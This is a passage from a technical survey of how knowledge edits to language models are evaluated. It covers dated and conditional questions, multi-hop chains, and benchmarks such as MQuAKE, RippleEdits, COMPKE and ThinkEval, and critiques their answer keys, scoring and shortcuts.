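They also built TKEMQA, a dataset of 2,000 dated questions, with 500 each at one, two, three and four hops. One question asks which continent contains the country where Taiwan's head of government is a citizen "after 2023". The edits make Chen Chien-jen head of government and, falsely, a citizen of Algeria, so the answer is Africa. Each item also has two questions about the past, such as who headed the government from 2019 to 2023. The questions about the past take one hop, but the question about the present can take up to four, so they are not contrast pairs. A model could do worse on the question about the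 present because it needs more hops.

A second version, TKEMQA-HK, adds the historical facts to the stored edits. Comparing the two versions is useful because the added facts are true and the questions stay the same.

| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, correct (%) | Present, history not stored | Present, history stored | Past, history not stored | Past, history stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeLLo | 82 | 56 | 38 | 73 |
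| PokeMQA | 70 | 50 | 28 | 68 |
| TEMPLE-MQA | 86 | 86 | 41 | 82 |

Storing past facts made MeLLo and PokeMQA much worse at questions about the present, presumably because they retrieved facts from the wrong period. TEMPLE-MQA did not get worse, but it answered only 41 percent of questions about the past when the answers weren't in its memory. Its score of 97 percent on ATOKE therefore mainly measures its ability to retrieve dated facts, and is weak evidence of what the language model itself remembers.

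TEMPLE-MQA might also handle the Lindqvist pair poorly. As published, its filter keeps a stored fact only if the fact starts and ends within the period in the question. For a question about 2019, it would discard the Northfield Gazette job because that job began in 2016. The rule works for a question about "from 2019 to 2023" when the stored fact has exactly those dates. Such questions test whether a system can match dates, which is easier than recognising that a year falls inside a longer period.

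### Why a weight edit ignores the year

A ROME edit responds only to k, the pattern of activity at the subject's name. In "Who employed Mara Lindqvist in 2019?", the year comes after the name, so k is the same whatever the year. The edit therefore can't produce different values for 2019 and 2022.

The year could affect k if it came first, as in "In 2019, who employed Mara Lindqvist?" Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM Edit*, found that it has little effect even then. They compared the internal states of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct at the end of the subject's name for different dates. In layers 4 to 8, where locate-then-edit methods make their changes, the cosine similarity was at least 0.97, on a scale where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. For a weight change ΔW, they write

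‖ΔW k_new − ΔW k_old‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ × ‖k_new − k_old‖

and treat the last term as practically zero, so that no edit at this point can separate the dates. That is slightly too strong. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.97 still differ by about a quarter of that length, so an edit could in principle tell them apart, though it would probably need a large change to the weights.

The model does use the date, but in a different part of the network. Huang and colleagues scrambled either the subject or the date in 500 questions and restored the model's internal states one at a time, as Meng and colleagues had done for undated facts. Information about the date mostly reached the end of the question through attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on earlier words, and affected the answer in later layers. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, had already identified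 attention heads that matter for recalling facts by year, and could influence the answer by strengthening their activity.

PRISM Edit makes use of this. It looks for a single value v from which the model's later layers will produce the new answer when the question has a recent date, the old answer when it has an earlier date, and the new answer when it has no date. To test it, Huang and colleagues built TimeConflict, with 22,708 changes in Wikidata across 24 relations, such as employer and head coach. Their strictest measure is a pair score. These are the results for LLaMA-3 after 1,000 edits in batches of 100:

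| TimeConflict, real changes (%) | Recent date | Earlier date | Both right | No date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 9.5 | 15.7 | 2.9 | 9.2 |
| MEMIT | 11.9 | 13.4 | 4.0 | 14.9 |
| METO | 30.5 | 39.7 | 13.1 | 20.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 43.6 | 49.6 | 19.4 | 34.1 |
| PRISM Edit | 59.2 | 60.8 | 37.4 | 61.7 |

AlphaEdit answered 43.6 percent of questions correctly for one date and 49.6 percent for the other, but its pair score, the share of facts with both questions right, was only a fifth. If the two results were independent, the pair score would be about 22 percent. It would normally be higher, because some facts are easier than others at any date. On a dated version of CounterFact, MEMIT's pair score was 20.2 percent against an expected 28.8 percent. This suggests that learning one of the two answers interferes with the other.

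TimeConflict measures the loss of historical knowledge differently from ATOKE. LLaMA-3 knew few of the earlier facts before editing, and Huang and colleagues gave every editing method the old fact along with the new one. A correct answer about the past therefore usually shows that the model learned the old fact during editing, not that it kept what it already knew.

The scoring uses string matching, so an output that names both the old and the new employer would pass both questions. The tester should also check that each answer leaves out the other employer.

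Questions without a date need their own test, because people usually leave the date out, and a model that can use a date correctly may still give an old answer without one. With AlphaEdit, only 34 percent of answers to undated questions gave the current fact. In a smaller experiment on 100 facts, PRISM Edit scored between 36 and 45 percent when trained without undated prompts and at least 69 percent when trained with them.

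### Old facts that return

An edited model sometimes gives the new answer and then retracts it. In *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happened with false edits from MQuAKE. On LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, the rate for direct questions ranged from 4.1 to 29.3 percent, depending on the editing method. The rate rose sharply when the prompt mentioned both the old and new answers and asked the model to say more about the subject.

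Including a short history of the change in the prompt brought the rate close to zero. For an edit that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the history might describe how workers dismantled the tower and moved it there under a diplomatic agreement. This may work because both facts can then be true, at different times. An edit that contains only the new fact gives the model no way to reconcile them. But the model read the history in the prompt, so the result doesn't show that adding dates to an ordinary edit would make it work better.

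### Dates that models have already read about

Tests that use real changes become less useful as newer models learn of those changes in training. Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, criticise MQuAKE-T, a set of multi-hop questions about real changes, for this. Huang and colleagues address the problem with a second version of TimeConflict, which replaces each real successor with a random name of the right kind. On this version, PRISM Edit's pair score fell from 37.4 to 22.8 percent and AlphaEdit's from 19.4 to 6.5. Prior knowledge can explain only part of these drops, because the unedited model's score on recent dates fell by only about 8 points, from 9.5 to 1.6 percent. The random names may also be less plausible and so harder to learn.

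ParallelEvents, by Zheng and colleagues, describes invented elections, tournaments and disasters from 2030 to 2035. Current models can't have been trained on accounts of these events, and most of the events don't contradict anything the models have learned.

However, a model may decline to answer questions about future dates. With three methods that retrieve facts and put them in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B answered an average of 17 percent of these questions correctly and declined to answer 73 percent, even when the prompt contained the relevant facts. Models often learn in training to decline questions about things they can't know, and a date in 2032 may trigger that behaviour. A tester should count refusals separately from wrong answers, since a model that declines to answer hasn't necessarily ignored the date or lost the fact.

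### Conditions other than time

A condition can also concern nationality, place or membership of a group. Cheng, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *COMPKE*, ask which Italian worked on both *Life Is Beautiful* and *The Legend of 1900*. In their illustration, two Italians, Giuseppe and Ennio, worked on both films. After an edit makes Ennio American, Giuseppe is the only right answer.

COMPKE has 11,924 questions of this kind, built from Wikidata. They differ from earlier tests in two main ways. First, a relation can have several objects, such as the actors in a film, and an edit can add some, remove some and keep others. Second, the questions ask for items that appear in both of two lists (an intersection) or in either (a union). Nearly all the questions need several facts, so they are harder than constrained questions in the strict sense.

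Write A for the set of right answers before the edit, A′ for the set after it, and M for the set that the edited model gives. COMPKE averages two scores:

- share of new answers given = |M ∩ (A′ \ A)| / |A′ \ A|
- share of unchanged answers given = |M ∩ A′ ∩ A| / |A′ ∩ A|

Here A′ \ A is the set of answers that are right only after the edit. Neither score penalises wrong answers. In the film example, a model that still names both Giuseppe and Ennio gets full marks for the unchanged answer, although the edit has not changed its response, and there is no new answer to score. The share of the model's answers that are right, |M ∩ A′| / |M|, would reveal the mistake.

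Scores were low even under these generous rules:

| COMPKE, average score (%) | 1 edit | 100 edits | 3,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT | 28.6 | 24.5 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MeLLo | 15.6 | 13.8 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MEMIT | 19.1 | 17.1 | 17.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MeLLo | 16.0 | 13.5 | 11.6 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, MeLLo | 47.1 | 40.6 | 35.6 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, PokeMQA | 24.2 | 22.4 | 21.2 |
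| GPT-4o-mini, MeLLo | 23.6 | 22.0 | 20.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, PokeMQA | 39.5 | 38.4 | 31.7 |

The two rows for GPT-4o-mini may be swapped, because the paper's abstract gives 39.5 as MeLLo's score. All these models are much weaker than those of late 2026.

Some of MEMIT's success on small models comes from answers that repeat the edit. One edit changed Ted Schroeder's places of education to the Wharton School and the University of Cambridge. When asked which institutions both he and Laurene Powell Jobs had attended, the edited Qwen2.5-3B named Wharton and Cambridge, though the right answer was only Wharton. It repeated the whole list from the edit without applying the condition about Jobs, but still got full marks for the new answer.

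MeLLo sometimes skipped the step of comparing two lists, because none of the worked examples in its original prompt required it. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a question about the country of the person who directed both *Thief* and *Ali*. MeLLo looked up each film separately, found Michael Mann both times and answered "Italy", the country in the edit. But *Thief* alone would have led to the same answer, so this question doesn't test whether a system checks the second condition. A better question would use two films that each have several directors but share only one.

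A model may score low on COMPKE because it can't apply the condition or because it doesn't know the facts. To find out which, the tester could first ask for each list separately, such as Schroeder's institutions and then Jobs's. If the model gives both lists correctly but fails on the combined question, it has trouble applying the condition.

### When a condition makes a question easier

In MRLF-Bench, all four models score higher on constrained questions than on paraphrases, even before editing. Cao and colleagues don't explain why. The condition may help an unedited model guess, because a year, a place or a job title narrows the range of plausible answers. It can also remove ambiguity. "Who employed Mara Lindqvist?" has two right answers, and a model loses marks if it gives the one missing from the answer key. Adding "in 2019" leaves only one right answer.

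Both explanations are inferences, and contrast pairs would help test them. If the condition only supplies general clues, a model will often give the same answer for 2019 and 2022, and its pair score will be far below its average score on the individual questions. If the condition removes ambiguity and the model uses it properly, the two scores should be close.

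## Multi-hop questions

A multi-hop question makes the model combine an edited fact with at least one other fact. The earlier question about the country where Mara Lindqvist worked in 2022 takes two steps, or hops, from Lindqvist to Oslo and then from Oslo to Norway.

### A chain of facts

*MQuAKE* (2023), the paper behind the most popular benchmark for such questions, represents each question as a chain of triples:

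C = ⟨(s₁, r₁, o₁), (s₂, r₂, o₂), …, (sₙ, rₙ, oₙ)⟩, with sᵢ₊₁ = oᵢ

A multi-hop question is based on a chain of facts in which the object of each fact is the subject of the next. The question mentions only the first subject and the relations, and the answer is the last object, oₙ. An edit replaces one of the objects, oᵢ, with a new one, and the rest of the chain continues from the new object.

Take the question "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" and an edit that replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak:

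- Before: (United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson), (Boris Johnson, spouse, Carrie Johnson)
- After: (United Kingdom, head of government, Rishi Sunak), (Rishi Sunak, spouse, Akshata Murty)

The answer changes because the question now leads to a different person. The edit request doesn't mention either marriage, and both are unchanged. The model must therefore already know whom Sunak married, and if it doesn't, a wrong answer isn't evidence that the edit failed. MQuAKE includes only chains whose individual facts GPT-J could recall, so anyone testing another model has to repeat this check.

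The position of the edited fact in the chain also matters. In the Sunak example it comes first, so the final answer is a name that does not appear in the edit. If an edit gave Johnson a different wife, the edited fact would come second, and the answer would be the new name in the edit request. A model that repeats that name whenever a question relates to the subject would then pass without reasoning.

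### How MQuAKE builds and scores its questions

The chains come from Wikidata and use only 37 relations and the most common fifth of its entities. Each chain has two to four hops, and GPT-3.5-turbo turned it into three differently worded questions.

MQuAKE-CF contains about 9,200 cases, each with up to four false edits. Most papers use a subset of 3,000 cases, with 1,000 for each chain length. MQuAKE-T contains 1,868 cases based on real changes, but its variety is limited because the cases share only 96 different edits and three-quarters of the cases have two hops.

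The scoring is lenient because a model passes a case if it correctly answers any one of three wordings of the question. If a model had a 30 percent chance of answering each wording correctly, and the three results were independent, it would pass 1 − 0.7³ = 66 percent of cases. Results for different wordings of the same question are not independent, so the real effect is smaller, but the scores still aren't comparable with those from benchmarks that ask each question once.

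### Errors in the answer key

Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *MQUAKE-REMASTERED*, checked the data and found five kinds of error. These are the figures for the 3,000-case subset:

| Error | Example | Cases affected |
|---|---|---|
| One case's edit changes a fact that another edited case relies on | Two edited cases share a hop, but only one of them edits it | 998, with all 3,000 edited |
| An edit changes a fact that an unedited case relies on | Kamal Haasan becomes a US citizen, while another question assumes his real citizenship | 2,013, with 100 edited |
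| The question leaves out a hop | "Which religion does Albert Mohler follow?" should ask about his employer's religion | 672 |
| Two edits contradict each other | Nintendo makes the Ford Mustang, and so does Fiat | 3 |
| Duplicate cases | | 4 |

The paper's headline claim is that up to 33 or 76 percent of MQuAKE is corrupted. The 33 percent is the 998 cases in the first row, which affect published results because many papers apply all 3,000 sets of edits together. The 76 percent is the share of MQuAKE-T cases with the second kind of error when 100 cases are edited. These errors arise only if the tester also asks about unedited cases, which the original procedure didn't do. Zhong and colleagues argue that testers should ask about them, to catch damage to unedited facts.

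The MQuAKE team released a corrected subset in September 2024 that removes clashes between edited cases, but not the incomplete questions or duplicates. Zhong and colleagues rewrote all the questions with a larger model, Llama-3.1-405B, and wrote software that hides any edit that would clash with the case under test. Hiding edits works only for methods that keep them in a separate memory, so they also made a version with 6,334 cases for methods that change weights.

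The corrections matter most for methods that work well. With 1,000 cases edited, MeLLo scored between 14 and 15 percent on Vicuna-7B on every version of the data. GWalk, the researchers' own method, looks up each hop in a graph of edited triples. It scored 36 percent on the original data, 41 percent on the official correction and 57 percent on the remastered version. Wrong answer keys have little effect on the score of a method that would have failed anyway, so older papers that used MQuAKE have probably understated how far ahead the best methods were. Some of GWalk's gain may also come from the clearer questions.

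### Six consequences of one edit

MQuAKE tests whether a model can follow a chain through an edited fact. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, test six kinds of consequence, all within two hops of the edit. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has 2,000 recent additions to Wikidata, 1,000 false edits about randomly chosen subjects and 1,000 false edits about popular ones. They illustrate the six criteria with an edit that gives the musician Prince an extra sibling, Nicholas Carminowe:

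- Logical generalisation: being a sibling works both ways, so Prince is now Carminowe's sibling.
- Compositionality I: the professions of Prince's siblings now include Carminowe's.
- Compositionality II: the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, now include Carminowe.
- Subject aliasing: Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling, since he is the same man.
- Preservation: Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling.
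- Relation specificity: Prince's mother is still the same person.

Only the first three criteria require reasoning from the edit. Aliasing is a kind of paraphrase, and the last two criteria test specificity, so an average over all six hides the distinction that graded questions are meant to reveal. The edited fact comes first in the chain in Compositionality I and second in Compositionality II.

Before scoring a method, Cohen and colleagues removed edits that had failed on the direct question, and test questions that relied on facts the model didn't know. The failures that remain are therefore mostly failures to use a fact that the model can state. They compared weight edits with a very simple alternative, which puts a sentence beginning "Imagine that" and containing the new fact in front of the question. These are the results for LLaMA-7B, averaged over the three sets of edits:

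| LLaMA-7B, correct (%) | ROME | Fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | 31 | 63 |
| Compositionality I | 40 | 78 |
| Compositionality II | 39 | 78 |
| Subject aliasing | 97 | 100 |
| Preservation | 72 | 100 |
| Relation specificity | 40 | 75 |

On each of the three reasoning criteria, the model did about twice as well when it could read the fact. It could evidently make many of these inferences, so a general inability to reason can't explain ROME's low scores. The comparison isn't perfectly matched because the filtering left a different set of edits for each method.

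The two methods also produced different kinds of wrong answers. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 failures from each method by hand. With the fact in the prompt, LLaMA declined to answer in 71 percent of its failures, for example by writing "unknown". With ROME, the model declined to answer in 45 percent of failures, gave a wrong object or unrelated text in 35 percent, and gave its pre-edit answer in the remaining 20 percent.

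RippleEdits covers 54 relations, more than MQuAKE but still a small part of what people ask about. UniEdit, a 2025 benchmark, draws its edits from 25 subject areas and samples chains of facts around each edit to test a wider range of consequences.

### Direct answers and chain of thought

A model that answers the Lindqvist question directly has to make both hops before it writes anything. With chain of thought, it can first write "In 2022 she worked in Oslo", and the second hop then becomes an ordinary question about Oslo.

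Requiring a direct answer to a multi-hop question tests whether the model can combine the facts internally, while allowing chain of thought tests whether it recalls the edited fact as it writes out its reasoning and then stays consistent with it. A model that fails the first test and passes the second may still be useful in practice, but a tester who reports only one score can't tell which ability is missing.

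Cai and colleagues tested EngramEdit, the method that changes stored vectors for short word sequences, on LongCat-Flash-Lite using the edits from 3,000 MQuAKE cases. They asked the questions with and without chain of thought. EngramEdit was about level with fine-tuning on direct answers, but with chain of thought it scored nearly three times as high as the best competing method and led on questions of two, three and four hops. The researchers suggest this is because the written steps contain the word sequences that trigger the edited vectors. In a direct answer to a question about "the station's country", those words might never appear. If the 3,000 cases came from the uncorrected subset, about a third have unreliable answers, though this affects every method in the comparison.

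### Checking every hop

A correct final answer doesn't guarantee correct steps. Suppose a model reasons that Lindqvist worked in Bergen in 2022, and that Bergen is in Norway. Its answer is right, but it has the city wrong. Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *PokeMQA*, introduced hop-wise accuracy to catch such cases. They prompt the model to split the question into simpler ones and answer each in turn, then compare its intermediate answers with the correct chain:

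hop-wise accuracy = (number of questions with every intermediate and final answer right) / (number of questions)

They tested LLaMA-2-7B on both parts of MQuAKE, editing one case at a time:

| LLaMA-2-7B, correct (%) | MQuAKE-CF, final answer | MQuAKE-CF, every hop | MQuAKE-T, final answer | MQuAKE-T, every hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 28.2 | 7.3 | 56.5 | 33.9 |
| ROME | 13.1 | 5.4 | 24.9 | 18.0 |
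| MEMIT | 15.0 | 6.4 | 30.9 | 24.0 |
| MeLLo | 33.6 | 9.9 | 97.7 | 0.2 |
| PokeMQA | 44.1 | 30.6 | 75.4 | 60.4 |

On MQuAKE-T, MeLLo with LLaMA-2 gave the right final answer in 97.7 percent of cases but almost never got every hop right. Gu and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts. Each MQuAKE-T case has only one edit, so MeLLo's memory held a single fact, the only one it could retrieve. A model that copies the object from that fact is right whenever the edited fact is the last hop. When the memory held all 96 edits, final-answer accuracy fell to 62.6 percent. With one edit, the stronger GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct scored lower than LLaMA-2 on final answers (88.1 percent) but got every hop right in 52.8 percent of cases.

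Hop-wise accuracy works only if the model writes its steps in a fixed format, so it can't be used for direct answers or free-form chain of thought. It also counts an answer as wrong if the model skips a step or merges two, even if everything the model writes is true. This may explain some of MeLLo's missing chains.

The table also compares methods that edit the weights (MEMIT and fine-tuning) with methods that retrieve each edited fact and put it in the prompt (MeLLo and PokeMQA). The advantage of the prompt methods grows when 100 cases are edited together. PokeMQA still gave the right final answer in 37.3 percent of MQuAKE-CF cases and MeLLo in 20.0 percent, compared with 9.4 percent for MEMIT and 2.4 percent for fine-tuning.

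Part of PokeMQA's lead may come from training on data similar to the test. Gu and colleagues trained its retrieval component on MQuAKE cases outside the test subset, after removing edits that shared a subject and relation with the test. In the remastered 6,334-case version of MQuAKE, with every case edited, PokeMQA on Vicuna-7B answered 31 percent of the edited cases in the training part and 3 percent of those in the test part. Zhong and colleagues found that GWalk's score also fell, from 62 to 45 percent, so the test cases are harder in general, but PokeMQA's drop is much larger.

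### What the separate hops predict

A low multi-hop score could mean that the model can't combine facts, or that it doesn't know one of them. To distinguish these, a tester can ask about each hop separately. Suppose the model answers the first hop correctly 90 percent of the time and the second 80 percent. If the two results are independent, it knows both facts in

0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

or 72 percent of cases. A model that always combines the facts it knows, and never gets there any other way, would score 72 percent on the two-hop questions. A lower score suggests that it often fails to combine them. A higher one suggests that it sometimes reaches the answer by a shortcut, without both facts.

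As with contrast pairs, the two results are seldom fully independent. Questions about famous people tend to be easy at both hops, which raises the share of cases where the model knows both facts, while an edit that damages the model near the subject's name could lower it. Fortunately, the two separate scores, a and b, limit how wrong the assumption can be:

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ share with both hops right ≤ min(a, b)

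If a model answers the first hop correctly in 90 percent of cases and the second in 80 percent, it must get both right in between 70 and 80 percent of cases. A two-hop score of 75 percent is therefore not evidence of a shortcut, but a score of 85 percent would be. When the separate scores are lower, the range can be much wider, which makes their product a weak guide. If both scores are 50 percent, for example, the model could get both hops right in anywhere from zero to 50 percent of cases. It is better to find the cases where the model gets both hops right and measure how often it answers the combined question correctly in those cases.

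He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, provide the scores needed for this comparison. They used ROME to insert single facts into GPT-J and asked two-hop questions from MQuAKE. In some, the edited fact was the first hop. For example, an edit makes the Eiffel Tower the tallest building in the world, and the question asks which country the tallest building is in. In others it was the second hop, as when an edit moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain. They put examples of direct answers in the prompt to discourage the model from writing out its reasoning. The two middle rows apply the formulas above to their results for edits in layer 5:

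| GPT-J with ROME, correct (%) | Edited fact first (240 cases) | Edited fact second (359 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| First hop alone | 92.5 | 74.9 |
| Second hop alone | 90.8 | 79.7 |
| Both, if independent | 84.0 | 59.7 |
| Both, lowest possible | 83.3 | 54.6 |
| Two-hop question | 28.3 | 3.9 |

When the edited fact came first, the model could answer both single questions in at least 83.3 percent of cases, but it answered the combined question in only 28.3 percent. This 55-point gap can't be explained by how errors on the two single questions overlap. When the edited fact came second, the model almost never gave the new answer, although it knew both facts in more than half of the cases.

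The edit accounts for only part of the gap. In a related count, unedited GPT-J got 121 two-hop questions right, and the model with a first-hop edit in layer 5 got 85. These counts don't quite fit the percentages in the table, so the scoring may differ slightly. Still, they suggest GPT-J was already poor at combining facts and the edit made it worse. A tester should compute the product for the unedited model too.

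In many of the new errors, the edited model gave the first-hop answer, naming the Eiffel Tower when asked for the country. When He and colleagues removed the first-hop answer from the model's output, the number of correct answers rose from 85 to 121, the same as for the unedited model. The same correction added only four correct answers for the unedited model.

The layer also matters, since *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* found that models retrieve later hops from deeper layers than single facts. He and colleagues therefore tried putting copies of the edit into six layers. When the edited fact came second, the two-hop score rose from 3.9 to 39.8 percent, close to the 46 percent expected from accuracy on the separate hops after this edit, assuming independence. The gain may not reflect successful reasoning, because the right answer to these questions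 is the new object in the edit, so a model that overuses that object will pass. The six-layer edit made such overuse common. On CounterFact's questions about neighbouring subjects, the score fell from 76.3 percent with one copy of the edit to 17.0 percent with six. When the edited fact came first, so that repeating the new object didn't help, the two-hop score fell slightly, from 28.3 to 23.3 percent.

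### Consequences drawn from general rules

MQuAKE's chains consist of particular facts. Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, test consequences that follow from general rules. They use AMIE3, a program that finds regularities in a collection of facts, on data from DBpedia, a public database. A language model then writes questions from the rules and the facts. One rule is that married people have the same nationality:

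spouse(X, Y) ∧ citizenship(X, Z) ⇒ nationality(Y, Z)

If an edit makes the actress Valerie Hobson Australian, the benchmark expects her husband to become Australian too.

The paper reports a gap of up to 24 F1 points between questions about the edits and questions about their consequences. F1 measures the overlap in words between the answer and the reference, here on a scale from 0 to 100. Fine-tuned GPT-2 large had the largest gap, scoring 24.6 on the edited facts and 0.5 on the consequences. When edited with ROME instead, GPT-2 large scored 10.2 and 6.1.

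These results are weak evidence about reasoning, because the edits themselves mostly failed. No method on this dataset gave exactly the right answer to more than 8 percent of questions about the edited facts, and a model can't reason from a fact it hasn't learned. A third method, Knowledge Neurons, changes individual units that seem to express a fact. On GPT-2 XL, it scored 1.3 on the edited facts and 14.3 on their supposed consequences. The second score may be higher because many of the questions don't depend on the edit. That is likelier than Moteu Ngoli and colleagues' interpretation, which is that the method generalises well. For example, the expected answer to a sample question about Carl Sagan's occupation is "author", which a model could know from its ordinary training. Scores for the unedited models would have shown how often this happened.

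### Old facts that remain deducible

An edit can also leave behind facts that lead back to the old answer. *ThinkEval* (Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2025) gives the example of an edit that moves Harry Potter from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny, another school of magic. The edited model may answer "Ilvermorny" when asked directly which school Harry attends. But if its other answers still place Harry in Gryffindor and Gryffindor at Hogwarts, anyone can work out the old answer by asking a few questions.

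To find such routes, Baser and colleagues ask the unedited model to explain its answers step by step and break the explanations into triples. People remove the false triples and add missing ones, producing a graph of what this model associates with the fact. The researchers take chains of up to five steps from the graph and put them to the edited model as linked questions, with each answer leading to the next question. Their Indirect Fact Recovery score measures how far these chains still lead to the original fact. They call a fact "deep edited" up to n steps if it cannot be deduced in n or fewer steps from what the model has retained.

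Their dataset has 1,406 such chains, which they used to test five weight-editing methods on three models. In a case study of AlphaEdit, more than 80 percent of the samples still revealed the original fact indirectly. The methods also had trouble suppressing these indirect routes without damaging related facts that should have stayed the same.

Each MQuAKE question covers the whole chain, whereas each ThinkEval question covers one hop. ThinkEval therefore tests whether the model's separate answers are consistent with the edit, not whether the model can combine facts. A model could answer every MQuAKE question about Ilvermorny correctly and still give separate answers from which a persistent user could infer the original answer, Hogwarts.

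### What an edit leaves open

It isn't obvious that Harry should leave Gryffindor. Perhaps Ilvermorny has a house of that name in the edited world, or perhaps he changed schools after a few years. The edit doesn't settle this, and many benchmarks have the same difficulty. Peter Hase and colleagues raised the objection in 2024 in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*. They regard editing as a form of belief revision, which philosophers have studied for decades without finding a simple solution. Applied to Valerie Hobson's nationality, the argument goes like this:

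1. The edit request contains one false statement, that Hobson was Australian, and no other information about the world in which it is true.
2. The statement is true in many possible worlds. In one of them she grew up in Sydney and married an Australian, and in another she married the same British man as in reality.
3. Her husband's nationality differs between these worlds.
4. Choosing between them takes a judgement about which is more likely, and this depends on other beliefs.
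5. The request doesn't supply those beliefs, and a language model may not have a coherent set of its own.
6. The question about her husband therefore has no single right answer, and a model that fails it may have made a perfectly reasonable revision.

A natural response is to require the model to change as little as possible, which helps with Hobson but doesn't always give a single answer. Leaving Hobson's husband British is the smaller change, so by this standard the logical-rules benchmark marks the wrong answer as right. But the philosopher W. V. Quine asked what would follow if the composers Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots. Either Bizet would have been Italian or Verdi would have been French, and neither change is smaller.

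RippleEdits has the same problem. Cohen and colleagues illustrate relation specificity by saying that giving Prince a new sibling, Carminowe, should not change who Prince's mother is. But one of their rules for generating questions about logical consequences is that siblings have the same mother, so Prince's mother could be worked out from Carminowe's. The example and the rule are consistent only if Carminowe's mother changes instead. Prince and Carminowe could also be half-brothers with different mothers, in which case the rule would not hold and neither mother would have to change.

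One reply is to test only strict entailments, for which premise 3 is false. If Carminowe is Prince's sibling, then Prince must be Carminowe's sibling. Few questions are this clear. The answer to the Sunak question follows strictly only if the tester also assumes that Sunak's marriage stays the same. Assuming that unedited facts stay the same is a reasonable convention, and most of MQuAKE depends on it, but the tester has to state it and check that the assumed facts are compatible with all the edits. The 998 clashing cases in MQuAKE arose because the answer to each case was worked out as if the other edits had not been made.

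Testing only strict entailments also misses much of what makes an edit useful. Someone who learns that Lindqvist has joined a station in Oslo will expect her to live in or near the city, although she might work remotely. A model that never drew likely conclusions like this one would pass such a test but still be a poor source of information.

The other reply is to describe more of the world, which removes premise 5. Hase and colleagues do this with a partly synthetic dataset based on Wikidata. An idealised reasoner uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each related statement should be after an edit. The test can then compare the model's probabilities with the reasoner's, for probable consequences as well as certain ones. Others write detailed fictional worlds for the model to learn from. However, a fuller description may contain the answer. If the text says that Hobson's husband was Australian,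 the question about him tests recall instead of reasoning.

Edits that reflect real changes avoid most of the difficulty, because their consequences are already on record. For example, a tester can look up who was married to the prime minister after Sunak took office. But newer models may already have been trained on text about such changes. For false edits, a tester can at least list the facts that each answer depends on, check that the edited model still reproduces them, and score consequences that follow strictly separately from those that are only probable.

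## Telling memorisation from reasoning

Suppose an edited model answers "Norway" when asked in which country Mara Lindqvist worked in 2022. It may have recalled that she worked in Oslo and that Oslo is in Norway, but it could also have reached the answer more easily, by guessing from her Scandinavian surname or from the word "Norwegian" next to her name in the text used for the edit. A rank 4 question tests reasoning only if the tester can rule out these shortcuts.

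### Definitions that a test can use

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) distinguishes three ways a model can get a question right. Memorisation reproduces a sequence of tokens almost exactly as the model saw it, and usually fails if the wording changes much. Comprehension, as the paper uses the term, relies on a learned association that survives rewording. For example, a model can answer "populated areas" when asked where someone would go to find people, because the words are closely related. Reasoning is a search through intermediate concepts, where each result helps determine the next step and when to stop.

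Two changes make these definitions more useful for knowledge edits. First, a model might have a direct link between "Lindqvist's country in 2022" and "Norway". Nwadike and colleagues would call this comprehension if it survived rewording, but a model that relies on it isn't using the fact about Oslo, so at rank 4 it should count as memorisation. Second, their definition of reasoning is too demanding, because a question that always takes the same two steps hardly needs a search. This leaves two working definitions:

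- Memorisation: the model retrieves a stored sequence, or a stored link between the question and its answer.
- Reasoning: the model derives the answer from the new fact and at least one other fact.

Changing the object that the edit inserts can distinguish reasoning from memorisation, because the two predict different answers. Suppose the edit inserts Oslo, and the correct answer to a multi-step question is "Norway" because Oslo is in Norway. If the edit had inserted Lima instead, a model that reasons would output "Peru", while a model with a stored link to "Norway" would still output "Norway".

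*The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) reports that other researchers define memorisation by its cause, measuring how much a prediction changes when they leave particular examples out of the training data. This is impractical for most of what a model has learned, but practical for an edit, because the tester controls the edit data.

A model can both memorise answers and reason. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) describes models fine-tuned on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. As the models memorised more of the training puzzles, they also got better at reasoning about such puzzles. A model that has memorised some answers may therefore still be able to reason, so the tester has to work out how it reached each answer.

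### Answers the model could already give

Some rank 4 answers are easy to guess without the edit. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) introduces EVOKE, a benchmark of false edits. One edit changes the musician Spike Hughes's place of origin from London to Philadelphia, and a two-hop question asks which famous food is associated with his city. The new answer is cheesesteaks. Some questions gave away what kind of answer to expect, so the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite them. Even after the rewriting, unedited GPT-J gave the new answer a higher probability than the original one on 31 percent of the multi-hop questions.

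After edits with ROME, the figure was 81 percent. A tester who reported only that figure would credit the edit with answers that the model already favoured. To control for this, the tester can ask the unedited model every rank 4 question and report the difference between the two scores, or keep only the questions that the unedited model gets wrong.

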